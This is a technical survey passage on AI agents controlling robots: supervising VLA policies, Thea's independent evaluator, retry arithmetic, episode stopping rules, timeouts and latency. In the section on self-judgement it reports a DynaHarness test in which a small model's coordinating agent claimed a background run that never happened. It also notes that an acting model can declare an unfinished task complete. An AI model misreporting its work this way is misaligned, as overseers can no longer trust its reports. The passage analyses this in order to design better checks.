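The pair did better than Astra alone on tasks π0.5 had been trained on, and worse on tasks it hadn't. This pattern is fairly clear, even though the RoboDojo figure for π0.5 alone is adapted from published results and the RoboCasa rows have only 25 episodes per cell. The Galbot team suggest that Astra can waste decisions correcting unsuitable proposals from π0.5.

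Supervision could also make the VLA perform worse. In one task involving setting up a coffee mug, π0.5 alone completed three of five episodes, while Astra completed none, with or without π0.5.

Checking every proposal takes many calls as well. The median RoboCasa episode involved 108 recorded model requests with π0.5 and 85 without it. Giving the VLA a goal to pursue takes far fewer. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system in which Astra picks a subgoal and π0.5 pursues it until a smaller model marks it complete. On tasks that depend on memory, such as finding an object seen earlier, the system succeeded 79.13% of the time with an average of 3.63 calls to Astra per episode. These tasks differ too much from RoboCasa's to show which arrangement works better, but setting a subgoal clearly lets one call cover more of a task.

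### HomeBody

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask in *HomeBody* whether a humanoid needs a VLA between the language model and its skills. Their system lets Astra call five skills on a Unitree G1: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer. They trained no new policy for it and collected no training data in the kitchen where they tested it.

The robot first explores the kitchen, recording camera images and laser scans from places Astra chooses. Astra uses them to build a digital copy of the room. The copy and the stored images let Astra account for things that are out of view when it plans.

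The skills take targets that Astra can supply from a picture or a map. Astra selects the object to pick up by marking it in the robot's camera image, and gives a 3D point for releasing it. The drawer skill lines the hand up with the handle, hooks it, and walks the robot backwards. Skills can correct small errors and retry by themselves, and they return the outcome so that Astra can change its plan.

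In one demonstration, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to throw away a bad carton. The medicine is out of sight, but Astra uses a stored image to find the right drawer. It then has the robot open the drawer with one hand, give the person the medicine, and discard the carton with the other hand.

This design is close to that of the table-setting agent, but it uses real hardware instead of a simulator. Astra doesn't calculate a grasp or balance the body, and it can combine the five skills in ways nobody scripted. But it can't wipe the table unless someone adds a skill for wiping. Two demonstrations in one kitchen show that the approach can work, but they don't show how often it does.

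### Will general models control robots directly?

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, expects general models to operate many kinds of robots. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) describes a robot as another tool that a language model can use, like a calculator or a web browser. The model would run in a data centre and wouldn't be tuned to any particular body. A car or a factory arm might need only a software update to give the model access to its sensors and commands.

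The prediction is mainly about how fast this could spread. Isola accepts that robots controlled by language models are still far less capable than dedicated systems. Isola also lists slow thinking, network delays and uncertain reliability as current limits, especially where safety matters, but suspects researchers can overcome them. Opening robots to outside models would also give hackers a way in.

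Some researchers go further and expect a general model to produce the movements too. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could be very good at both reasoning and action. According to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), Jim Fan of NVIDIA, one of the leaders of CaP-X, said in October that switching the team's framework to Astra raised its scores on every benchmark to about 99% overnight. Without the names of the framework and the benchmarks, it's hard to know how much Astra contributed to those scores.

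Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't take over everything in robotics because it is too slow, doesn't react well enough to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on board. A robot would still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

Speed matters more for some robot bodies than for others. An arm bolted to a table can stop while it waits for the model's response, and a cup on the table will usually still be there afterwards. A walking robot would fall over if it stopped to wait. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing the four-legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, more than 200 times the rate their models could manage.

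Specialized models can be slow too. Williams notes that the largest version of RT-2, the first VLA, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. The need for on-board control is harder to avoid, because a faster model doesn't help when the connection drops.

That objection applies to a robot controlled entirely by the general model, which Isola's proposal doesn't require. A model in a data centre could call `PickUp(cup_2)` while an onboard controller kept the robot upright and stopped it if the connection failed. Most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, reportedly expected some division of work like this between general and specialised models.

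## How does the agent find out whether an action worked?

A simulator can report exactly whether the virtual girl has picked up a teacup, because it computed the result itself. It stores what each hand is holding, so the harness can check a `PickUp` call by reading one value. Checking a placement takes a little more work. For a cup at position p and a place setting at position p_seat, the test might be

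‖p − p_seat‖ ≤ 5 cm, and the cup is upright

The answer is exact, although a person had to decide that 5 cm was close enough.

A robot that closes its gripper gets no report of whether the grasp worked. It sends its motors the same command whether the fingers close on the cup, on its rim or on nothing. Wang and colleagues contrast this with software, where a program that finishes returns an exit code showing whether it succeeded, and a failed test prints an error. A VLA also doesn't signal that it has finished, and keeps producing movements for as long as the harness calls it. *ENPIRE* (2026), in which coding agents improve robot policies on real hardware, treats verifying the outcome as part of a feedback loop that automated robotics research has lacked.

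### Where feedback can come from

| Source | What it can show about a teacup | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Which hand holds the cup, and exactly where the cup is | Whether the result is what the user wanted; a real robot has no such record |
| Force and position sensors | The fingers stopped 8 cm apart, so something is between them | Which object it is, or where a dropped cup landed |
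| The acting model's look at the next image | The cup seems to have left the table | Anything out of view, or anything the model misreads |
| A separate evaluator | The image seems to match a written success condition | The same hidden objects, and it can also misread the image |

Sensors can check an action quickly without a language model. If the gripper's fingers meet, the hand is empty. If they stop at about the width of a mug, the robot is probably holding something. A sudden drop in the load on the shoulder motor suggests that the mug has fallen. But a bowl of the same width and weight would give the same readings.

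Controller readings can't always establish whether an action worked. In one of Thea's logs, a humanoid was handing a basket of snacks to a seated man, and its controller reported that the arm had extended and the hand had opened. Those readings would have been the same if the basket had fallen on the floor. According to the model's reasoning trace, the controller's report alone was not enough to infer the handover. A camera check then confirmed that the basket was resting with the man.

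Someone or something still has to interpret the camera image. The table-setting agent does this itself when it reads the next observation, but the lockbox study showed that a model can easily misread the result of its own action.

Some systems mix these sources. *LLaMAR* (Nayak, Morrison Orozco and colleagues, 2024) used language models to direct several simulated robots at once. One model, the Verifier, decided which subtasks the robots had completed, such as moving a lettuce to the fridge. Nayak and colleagues present this as working without the simulator's verdict, but they add in a footnote that the simulator still reported whether each action had succeeded. The Verifier therefore had reliable information about whether each pick-up had worked, which a physical robot would have had to estimate.

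### How Thea's evaluator works

In Thea, a hook starts a separate evaluator after every manipulation, so the acting model can't skip it. The evaluator is also a language model, and it accepts images. Each manipulation tool comes with a post-condition, a few sentences describing how the world should look if the call succeeded. For `pick_up`, the post-condition might be that the object is between the fingers and no longer touching the table.

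The evaluator receives only the post-condition and the current camera images, not the acting model's reasoning or its claims about what happened. The acting model is not shown the post-condition. In the experiments, GPT-5.5 chose the actions and Qwen3.7-Plus judged them.

The timing depends on what is moving the robot. A generated program ends by itself, so the evaluator judges it once, as a success or a failure. A VLA has no natural end, so the evaluator judges after each short segment of movement and returns one of three verdicts:

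- `process`: the action is still under way and should continue
- `success`: the post-condition holds, so the action can stop
- `failure`: the action should stop, and the model should decide what to do

A step budget stops any run that never gets a final verdict.

A failure verdict includes the evidence and a probable cause. This one adapts an example from Wang and colleagues to the teacup:

```json
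{
  "status": "failure",
  "evidence": ["the cup is still on the table",
               "the gripper closed but did not lift it"],
  "failure_reason": "the robot was too far from the cup"
}
```

The evaluator doesn't recommend a next action. Wang and colleagues leave that to the acting model, which has the history of the task.

Because the evaluator sees only current images, the model's account can't bias it, but it also can't compare the scene before and after an action. It couldn't check whether a cup had moved 10 cm to the left unless something in the image marked the old position. The vision-language model that Fu and colleagues used to describe changes in CaP-X also gets the previous image, so it can make that comparison.

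The evaluator may also have to judge an action partly by what is missing from the image. When a robot dropped an empty juice bottle into a bin, the evaluator judged the action successful because the bin was centred below, both grippers were empty and no bottle was visible outside. A bottle that had rolled under the desk could have produced the same image. Better camera placement might help, but each installation has to arrange its own. According to the project's code page, Wang and colleagues expect whoever deploys Thea to supply the evidence for these checks.

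### How often is the evaluator right?

Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator at 90 moments from runs on three robots. A third of the moments came after a success, a third in the middle of an action, and a third after a failure the robot hadn't recovered from. Two people labelled each moment after watching the whole run, which gave them more information than the evaluator had.

| True state | Moments | Judged correctly | Wrongly judged a success |
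|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | 30 | – |
| In progress | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Failure | 30 | 28 | 2 |

Average accuracy was 93.3%, and all six errors were false successes. The sample was small, with 30 moments of each kind, so two misses in 30 failures are compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 22%. The test also scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show how often the evaluator gave the right cause for a failure.

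### The arithmetic of checking and retrying

If the agent doesn't check whether its actions worked, the chance that all n steps of a plan succeed is pⁿ, where p is the chance that each step succeeds. For five steps at p = 0.8, that is about 33%.

Now suppose that an evaluator judges each attempt correctly with probability a, and the agent tries again whenever the verdict is a failure. Each attempt can end in four ways:

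| What happened | Verdict | Probability | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | p · a | Moves on, correctly |
| Success | Failure | p · (1 − a) | Repeats a finished step |
| Failure | Failure | (1 − p) · a | Tries again, correctly |
| Failure | Success | (1 − p) · (1 − a) | Moves on with the step undone |

The two middle rows lead to a retry, so the probability of a retry is

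r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a

To finish the step properly on attempt j, the agent must first get j − 1 retries and then a success that the evaluator recognises. The probability of this is r^(j−1) · p · a. Adding up the cases for attempts 1 to k gives

p · a · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = p · a · (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

and a task of n steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power n.

Wang and colleagues use p = 0.8, a = 0.93 and k = 5. Then r = 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.242, and each step succeeds with probability 0.744 × 0.9992 / 0.758, or about 0.981. All five steps succeed about 91% of the time, compared with 33% without checking. The agent averages only about 1.3 attempts per step.

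Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts:

| Attempts allowed per step | Five-step success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 91% |

The first row is lower than 33% because the formula counts a step as failed if the evaluator wrongly rejects it and no attempts remain. In the last row, the remaining losses all come from failures that the evaluator passed as successes. More attempts can't recover those, so the evaluator's accuracy limits the task's success rate. If the evaluator guessed at random, the task would succeed 28% of the time with five attempts per step, which is worse than not checking at all.

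### Failures that retrying can't fix

The formula treats each retry as independent, with the same chance of success. That is reasonable if the gripper slipped, but if the cup is out of reach, every retry will fail for the same reason.

Suppose half of all failures are permanent in this way. At p = 0.8, a tenth of steps can never succeed, so the success rate per step is at most 0.9. The success rate over five steps is at most 0.9⁵, or 59%, even with a perfect evaluator and unlimited attempts. With Thea's figures of a = 0.93 and k = 5, that rate is about 56%, far below the 91% in the worked example.

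Wang and colleagues still consider the formula a lower bound for a well-designed harness, because the agent can respond to the cause of a failure by moving closer or choosing another grasp. This would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The argument holds for an out-of-reach cup if the robot can drive up to the table, but not for a cup in a locked cabinet or one the robot broke on its first attempt.

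A failure can also make the next attempt harder but not impossible. If the gripper knocks a cup onto its side, the agent needs a different grasp, and if the cup rolls away, the agent has to search for it. So 91% is best read as what checking could achieve when most failures are temporary or fixable.

### When every error is a false success

The formula also assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to miss a failure and to reject a success. Thea's evaluator made only the first kind of mistake. To separate them, let s be the probability that it accepts a real success and d the probability that it detects a real failure. A step then succeeds with probability

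p · s · (1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)d

The table compares different evaluators on the same five-step task, with p = 0.8 and up to five attempts per step.

| Evaluator | Five-step success |
|---|---|
| Misses 1 in 15 failures, never rejects a success | 92.0% |
| Rejects 1 in 15 successes, never misses a failure | 99.5% |
| Never wrong | 99.8% |

The first row uses the miss rate from Thea's test. At the same error rate, an evaluator that is too strict does much better than one that is too lenient. When the evaluator rejects a success, the agent usually just loses time retrying, although the retry could undo the work if the robot opens its hand to pick up a cup it's already holding. When the evaluator accepts a failure, the agent carries on without the cup.

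After a false success, Thea's scene graph would also wrongly list the cup as held. The agent may still discover the mistake later, because the evaluator also checks the placement and might detect that there's no cup at the seat. The formula doesn't account for this later check, so its estimate is somewhat pessimistic here.

The evaluator has to judge a VLA repeatedly during one action, and in the test it mistook an unfinished action for a success in 4 of 30 cases. If picking up a cup takes four segments of movement, the evaluator judges it three times before the end. If its errors were independent, the chance of judging all three correctly would be (26/30)³, or about 65%, so it would stop the action too early roughly a third of the time. In practice, the errors may cluster near the end of an action, when stopping early does less harm. The manipulations in Thea's published logs avoided this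 problem because they used programs that end by themselves.

One remedy, which Wang and colleagues propose as future work, is to gather more evidence before accepting that an action succeeded. If two independent checks each missed 1 failure in 15, both would miss only 1 in 225. A second image from the same camera wouldn't be independent if the hand still blocked the view, so the robot might have to move its head or use another camera.

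### How Thea compared on physical robots

The main experiments ran on the Astribot S1, a wheeled robot with two arms. Each method attempted three kinds of task:

| Level | Task | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Put one object from a table into a basket | 20 |
| L2 | Put every object on the table into the basket | 20 |
| L3 | Fetch a named object from one table and take it to another | 15 |

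Wang and colleagues compared Thea with three policies (ACT, LingBot-VLA-V2 and π0.5), a method based on SayCan, and a version of CaP-X that revised its program over several turns. They trained or fine-tuned each policy on 200 demonstrations per task. The SayCan and CaP-X methods used the same model (GPT-5.5) and tools as Thea. People judged the final results from recordings, rather than relying on Thea's online evaluator.

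Thea had the highest success rate at every level. The gap was small on L1 and widened towards L3, as the formula would predict, because longer tasks give unnoticed failures more chances to ruin the result. The trained policies couldn't detect failures mid-task and didn't recover from them. ACT doesn't take language instructions, so it didn't attempt L3.

Thea's manipulation tools drew on ACT and π0.5, two of the policies it was competing against, so better motor skills are unlikely to explain its lead over those two. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator. Thea also beat CaP-X, which received written descriptions of what had changed and whether the task was complete, so part of Thea's advantage may have come from its scene graph or from choosing one action at a time. Testing Thea with the evaluator switched off would have shown how much the checking contributed.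 The samples are also small. With 15 trials, a method that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

### Can a model judge its own actions?

Wang and colleagues keep the judge separate because they consider self-grading unreliable and biased. They cite one study in which language models struggled to correct their own reasoning and another in which models favoured their own writing. Neither study involved robots, but an embodied agent could similarly accept its own report that an action worked.

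A weak model can even report work that never happened. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes a test in which ASPIRE, a system that writes and repairs robot programs, ran on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with four billion parameters. One agent searched 187 times for a directory that didn't exist. The agent coordinating the work then reported a background run that didn't exist either. No run in the test carried out a single episode. This is an extreme result from a small model, but a harness that relied on the report could not have detected the problem.

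*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for self-judgement, using one model both to choose subtasks and to judge them. While a VLA moves the robot, this model periodically gets a summary of the scene and the robot's status. If a subtask isn't finished, the model can repeat it, switch to another policy or call a person.

Li and colleagues tested this on tidying a vanity table, a task with four subtasks, and averaged the results over 20 trials. The system did better than a VLA alone. It also did better than the product of the four subtask success rates, which is the success rate expected if the system never recovered from a failure. For example, if each subtask succeeded 80% of the time, that product would be 41%.

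A model can get useful results from judging subtasks that it chose itself. RoboClaw's model didn't produce the movements, though, because a separate VLA did, and it could check the images against the robot's status. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with an independent judge, so their result doesn't show whether using one would have helped.

*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) trains one model with eight billion parameters to plan, move the robot and estimate how far a task has progressed. The argument for training is that general models often give noisy judgements without it, while specialised judges may work only for the tasks, robots or scenes they learned from. A shared model can be cheaper to run than two, but it may make the same mistake when acting and when checking the result, such as taking a bowl for the cup.

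Thea also relies partly on self-judgement. The evaluator checks each manipulation, but the acting model decides when the whole task is finished, so it can still declare an unfinished task complete.

### Does it help to know why an action failed?

Even a bare failure message can be useful. Inner Monologue reported a failed skill with little more than "[success: no]", and this message, together with lists of visible objects, roughly doubled the completion rate in the kitchen. In Chen and Chen's text game, a script recovered from random failures by repeating any action that had no effect. An explanation of the failure would not have helped, because trying again was always the right response.

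Knowing the cause of a failure should help more when repeating the action can't work. If the message is only that the grasp failed, the model might try the same grasp again, whereas adding that the robot was too far away gives the model a reason to move closer first. Suppose again that half of failures persist however often the agent repeats the action, and that knowing the cause lets the agent fix half of those. The maximum success rate then rises from 90% to 95% for each step, and from 59% to 77% for five steps.

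The experiments don't yet show whether real agents gain this much. In one Thea demonstration, the robot received the evaluator's explanation of a failed grasp, moved to a better position, and succeeded. But the model also had a new camera image, which might have been enough to prompt the same correction. Thea's four published logs don't show whether the explanation helped, because all 13 of their manipulation verdicts are successes.

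In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues found that most models did better when they could read error messages and printed output and then write another program. These agents often recovered from mistakes in the code and from physical failures such as unstable grasps. But the agents without this feedback had only one attempt, so the gain reflects both the feedback and the extra attempts.

LLaMAR has a separate model, the Corrector, that gives a reason for each failure and suggests another action. If a robot can't pick up a tomato because it is too far away, the Corrector suggests moving closer. Nayak and colleagues report a 30% higher success rate than other multi-robot planners, but those planners differed from LLaMAR in many ways besides the Corrector. A direct test would compare the same agent with and without the reasons, keeping the failure verdicts the same.

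Such a test would also have to measure how often the evaluator's reasons for failure are right. If a robot drops a cup because it is slippery, but the evaluator attributes the failure to distance, the robot may drive closer and drop it again. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each verdict as a hypothesis. Thea can use the stated cause in the next attempt, but it saves a lesson for later tasks only after the current task ends, when the full record shows whether the agent recovered.

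## When does an episode end, and what happens when time runs out?

The table-setting episode ends when the agent calls `finish_task()` or when its three minutes run out. Other systems also end an episode when an automatic test confirms that the goal has been met, when the agent runs out of steps, or when an error prevents it from continuing. The same behaviour can count as a success under one stopping rule and a failure under another.

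| What ends the episode | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A goal test passes | *VABench* runs one after every action | The test may pass on a result that wouldn't last |
| The agent declares that it has finished | `finish_task()` in the simulated home, `finish` in REAL | The agent may be mistaken |
| The step budget runs out | 30 decisions in REAL; 50, 100 or 200 actions in *VABench* | An agent one step from the goal can score the same as one that never got started |
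| The clock runs out | Three minutes for the dining table | A slow model can look like an incapable one |
| Too many calls fail | REAL stops at an error it can't recover from | The harness may give up when another approach would have worked |

### Goal tests and declarations

A goal test is code that compares the simulator's record with a written condition. In *VABench*'s test for putting a cube in a bowl, the cube must rise at least 5 cm at some point and then rest within 5.5 cm of the bowl's centre with the gripper open. The bowl must also have moved less than 5 mm. The test for grasping a cube requires only that the gripper is closed and the cube is more than 5 cm above its starting height, so the episode ends in success even if the cube would have slipped out a second later.

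Because the test runs after every action, the model never has to recognise its own success. If it chooses to stop, the test hasn't yet passed, so the episode counts as a failure. The table-setting agent, however, has to decide for itself when the cups are in order. A robot in a real kitchen would have to do the same, so a score from a benchmark with an automatic test doesn't measure a skill the robot would need.

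### What a step budget allows

Step budgets from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because their steps differ in size. In REAL, one `nav_to` call can take the robot to another room. In *VABench*, one action moves the gripper at most 10 cm in a given direction or turns it at most 90 degrees, so carrying a cube 45 cm along one axis takes at least five actions. Eight of the 14 *VABench* tasks allow 50 actions, five allow 100, and stacking one cube on another allows 200.

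Camera moves and robot moves count toward the same action limit. A model that checks a bottle from four angles has four fewer actions left for picking it up, so it has to judge when it has seen enough. To test whether looking around was worth the actions it used, the researchers ran four models again without camera control. These models received five fixed views at every observation, which didn't count toward the limit, so they could use all their actions to move the robot.

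All four models did worse when they couldn't control the camera. Qwen3.8-max succeeded in 161 of 280 episodes with camera control and 78 without it. On the bowl task, it fell from 17 successes in 20 to one. Pressing a bell was an exception, rising from 16 successes to 19, perhaps because the fixed views already showed everything the model needed. Spending actions on the camera usually improved results, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the models gained from choosing their own angles or had trouble combining five images at once.

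The step limit can also change which agent looks better. In the lockbox study, the agent succeeded as often with images as with text but needed four fewer steps with images, so a limit of 11 steps would have made its success rate higher with images than with text.

### When a call keeps failing

When a call fails, REAL reports the failure to the model as feedback and ends the episode only if the system can't recover. In 60 episodes on a physical robot, Mi and colleagues had no unrecoverable crashes, although the manipulation policy succeeded on only 85.3% of 600 commands in their evaluation.

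A harness can also count how often the same call has failed. Suppose again that a tenth of steps can never succeed, and that the others fail about one time in nine. After one failure, the chance that the step is impossible is 50%. After two it is 90%, and after three it is 99%:

P(impossible after k failures) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^k)

A third identical attempt would therefore work only about 9% of the time. The harness could reasonably block further repeats, but it needn't end the episode, because the agent may still be able to move closer or start with a different cup.

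### Fitting three cups into three minutes

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the three minutes include the time the model spends thinking. This could decide whether the agent finishes.

Arranging three cups takes eight steps: one walk to the table, three pick-ups, three placements and a final `finish_task()`. If each step takes 6 seconds of thinking and 9 seconds of movement, 12 steps fit into 180 seconds, leaving four for retries. If thinking takes 15 seconds, each step takes 24 seconds and only seven fit. The third cup is in place after 168 seconds, but the model would not call `finish_task()` until 183 seconds.

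A person who judges only the table would give that a full score, but a harness that requires the agent to declare completion would record a failure. If the clock stops while the model is thinking, the agent has time for 20 movements in both cases and the difference disappears.

Six seconds is realistic. Mi and colleagues used a model of eight billion parameters to control a physical robot and measured an average of 68.4 seconds of model latency in episodes of 11.6 steps, or about 5.9 seconds per step. Larger reasoning models can take much longer. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), models played video games from text descriptions, and GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response. At that speed, only six steps would fit.

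Because of retries, delay has a larger effect than one would expect from the step counts. The table below assumes that each movement works 80% of the time and that the agent notices every failure and tries again. The agent has time to call `finish_task()` in the first three rows, but not in the last.

| Thinking per step | Movements that fit | Chance of placing all three cups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 14 | 99.8% |
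| 6 s | 11 | 95% |
| 10 s | 8 | 50% |
| 15 s | 7 | 21% |

Longer thinking might make each movement more likely to work, but with no time for retries, each of the seven movements would need to succeed 99.3% of the time to match the 95% in the second row.

The agent could also use its time better if the messages it receives included the time left. Given a line such as "20 seconds left", the model could put down the cup it is holding and not pick up another.

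### Three kinds of timeout

A timeout is a forced stop, and the harness's next step should depend on what was stopped. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Timeout on | Limit | What may have happened | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to the model | 20 s | The model is slow or the connection has dropped; no new action has started | Take a new observation and ask again |
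| One API call | 30 s | The arm may be moving, stuck or finished | Cancel, observe, then let the model decide |
| The episode | 180 s | A movement may still be in progress | Bring the body to a safe stop, then score the result |

A request to the model is the easiest to repeat, because nothing in the room changes until the harness executes a call. But the original reply may still arrive late, and if the harness executes both replies, the agent may pick up a cup and then immediately try to pick up another with the same hand. To prevent this, the harness can number its requests and discard any reply to an old one.

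The limits also have to fit inside one another. With 12 seconds of the episode left, a call shouldn't get its usual 30. The harness can give it

min(call limit, time left in the episode)

and can set aside a few seconds of that for stopping safely. The designers also have to decide what happens to a cup that is in the air when the episode ends. If the simulator freezes at 180 seconds, the cup isn't on the table. If the simulator lets the current movement finish, the cup may land in the right place and count towards the score.

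### Cancelling a movement

Suppose `MoveandPickUp` has been running for 30 seconds without returning. The hand may still be approaching the cup, it may have closed around the cup while the success message got lost, or the cup may be on the floor. The timeout is consistent with all three, so the harness should report the outcome as unknown, rather than failed, until it has checked the scene.

Repeating the call at once is risky because the arm could receive a second command while it is still following the first. Some commands also cause problems when they run twice. For example, running a command to move forward 30 cm twice moves the body 60 cm. A second call to `MovetoObject(BP_DiningTable_06_C_0)` leaves the body where it already is because the destination is fixed.

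ROS 2, the current generation of the ROS messaging software, has a standard way to handle long-running commands. It calls them actions, and each one uses four kinds of exchange:

- **Goal.** The harness sends the command to the program that controls the arm, which accepts or rejects it.
- **Feedback.** While the arm moves, the control program reports progress, such as the distance left to the cup.
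- **Cancel.** The harness asks for the movement to stop. The control program can refuse, and if it accepts, the arm may still take time to stop.
- **Result.** The control program reports that the action succeeded, was canceled or was aborted because of a problem.

The harness should wait for the result, not just for the reply to its cancel request. An arm can complete its movement before the cancellation takes effect, in which case the result may still be a success. This is how the exchange might go for a teacup:

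| Time | Exchange | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Goal | Pick up `BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C` with hand 0; accepted |
| 12 s | Feedback | The hand is 20 cm from the cup |
| 27 s | Feedback | The hand is 1 cm from the cup |
| 30 s | Cancel | Time limit reached; request accepted |
| 31 s | Result | Canceled |
| 32 s | New observation | Hand 0 is holding the cup just above the table |

The pick-up returns "canceled", but the cup is in the hand. An automatic retry by the harness would fail because the hand is full. The model can go straight to placing the cup if it instead reads "The pick-up timed out and the arm has stopped. Hand 0 is holding the cup."

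Feedback also allows a better rule than a fixed 30-second limit. If the distance to the cup hasn't changed for five seconds, the arm is probably stuck and the harness can cancel early. If the distance is still shrinking at second 30, a few more seconds may be enough.

How a robot can stop safely depends on its body and what it's doing. An arm holding a cup should keep its grip, because cutting the power could make it drop the cup. A walking robot has to reach a stable stance before it stops moving its legs. If no result arrives after a cancel request, the robot's state is unknown, and the harness should trigger a separate hardware stop instead of sending another movement command.

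### What happens when the world doesn't wait

People, pets and rolling objects can move while the model reasons, though cups on a table usually stay where they are. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment synchronous if it stands still while the model reasons and real-time if it keeps changing. Many simulators are synchronous because the software waits for the next command.

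Berman and colleagues expected response times to keep falling, so they paused their simulator to measure the best control the models could achieve. Without the pause, many tests would have failed just because the models were slow. A legged robot needs 83 commands a second, but even without reasoning, the models could send only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

Multiplying a delay by the speed of whatever is moving gives a rough idea of whether the delay matters. A cup rolling at 20 cm per second travels 1.2 metres if a model takes 6 seconds to respond. In 80 milliseconds it travels 1.6 cm, and a hand aimed at its old position might still catch it.

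The delay that matters is the time until the action takes effect, not just until the model responds. Pan and colleagues call the time from observation to response the response latency, and the time from observation to action the action age. In one of their games, Snake, a model chose to turn left when that was safe. Its response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had moved down a square before the turn took effect, and the turn led it into a fatal obstacle.

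There are several ways to include thinking time in a simulated test. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, let the simulator wait for the model and then run it forward by the number of frames it missed:

F = ⌈t × FPS⌉

Here t is the thinking time in seconds, FPS is the number of frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. At 30 frames per second, 6 seconds of thinking takes 180 frames, during which the agent stands still while everything else continues.

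This method makes the score depend on the speed of the computer running the model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids that by advancing the game clock a fixed amount for each token the model generates. This Token Clock makes results easier to compare between laboratories, but it ignores real differences in hardware, so deciding whether a particular robot can catch a cup still requires measuring the actual seconds.

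### How much does delay lower performance?

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the same games at different speeds in *Gym-Anything-RT* to separate slowness from lack of skill. They had AI agents build 100 small screen games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The tested models saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-6 Astra passed at the hardest difficulty, with its reasoning effort set to extra high.

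| Speed of the game | Passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

The games and the model stayed the same, so the extra time must account for most of the gain. Higher reasoning effort also helped only when the game was paused while the model reasoned. Astra passed 58% of paused games at low effort and 75% at extra high effort, but 8% and 9% at normal speed.

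One of the researchers played 20 of the games at normal speed, each for the first time, and passed nine. This is a small sample from one person, but it suggests that people can play many of the games at full speed.

Pan and colleagues found that pausing a game can change which model does better. They compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six kinds of game when the games were paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Jev averaged 13.51.

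Both studies used games where timing mattered, and Aggarwal and Welleck required their games to penalize delay, so the results are a better guide to catching a rolling cup than to arranging three still ones. Berman and colleagues also expect pausing to matter much less for a fixed arm than for a legged robot. Even so, Toropov had to adjust for latency when Astra controlled a physical two-armed robot.

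### Faster controllers underneath

The most direct remedy is to have the slow model choose the goal and something faster control the movement. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that VLAs typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds for a VLA running on a single consumer graphics card.

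A VLA can itself be divided in this way. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the model interprets the scene and instruction in one process and plans movements in another. The planning process replans at every control step using the latest available interpretation, so it never waits for a new one. However, that interpretation can be out of date. If someone points to a different cup, the arm keeps reaching for the original until the slower process updates its interpretation.

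Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested a similar division with language models alone. Their agent, AgileThinker, combines quick responses with longer planning. In three games, including the cooking game Overcooked, it consistently did better under time pressure than agents that used only one of the two.

The slow model can do all its work between attempts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average on new tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no calls to GPT-6.1-sol during play. In a one-round comparison, instructions based only on recordings of the failures didn't help. The average rose clearly only when GPT-6.1-sol tested its corrections and Jev also practised with the draft instructions at full speed.

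### Thinking during movement

If thinking takes T seconds and movement takes M seconds, a model that plans its next call while the body is still moving takes max(T, M) seconds per step instead of T + M. With 15 seconds of thinking and 9 of movement, the seven movements at the dining table would finish after 114 seconds instead of 168.

The saving depends on correctly predicting the result of the current movement. If the cup slips, the model has to discard the call it prepared and reason again. With 6 seconds of reasoning, 9 seconds of movement and a 20% failure rate, the average time per movement would be 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.2 seconds, compared with 15 seconds if the model waits for each result before reasoning.

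VLAs use the same idea on a much shorter timescale. A VLA predicts a run of movements at a time, called an action chunk. In synchronous operation, the robot carries out some or all of a chunk, then waits while the VLA predicts the next one. *SmolVLA* (2025) calls these pauses "blind lags". In asynchronous operation, the robot keeps following the old chunk while the VLA predicts the new one.

This removes the pauses but creates a mismatch. The new chunk starts from where the arm was when the camera took the picture, and the arm has moved since then. Researchers have tried several corrections:

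- *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* skips the part of the new chunk that covers the time spent computing it.
- *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) treats the new chunk as a partly completed picture. It keeps the movements that the robot will make before the prediction is ready and fills in the rest to match.
- *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the arm will be. If the arm is in state s₁ and will make movements a₁ and a₂ before the new chunk starts, the VLA plans from s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂.

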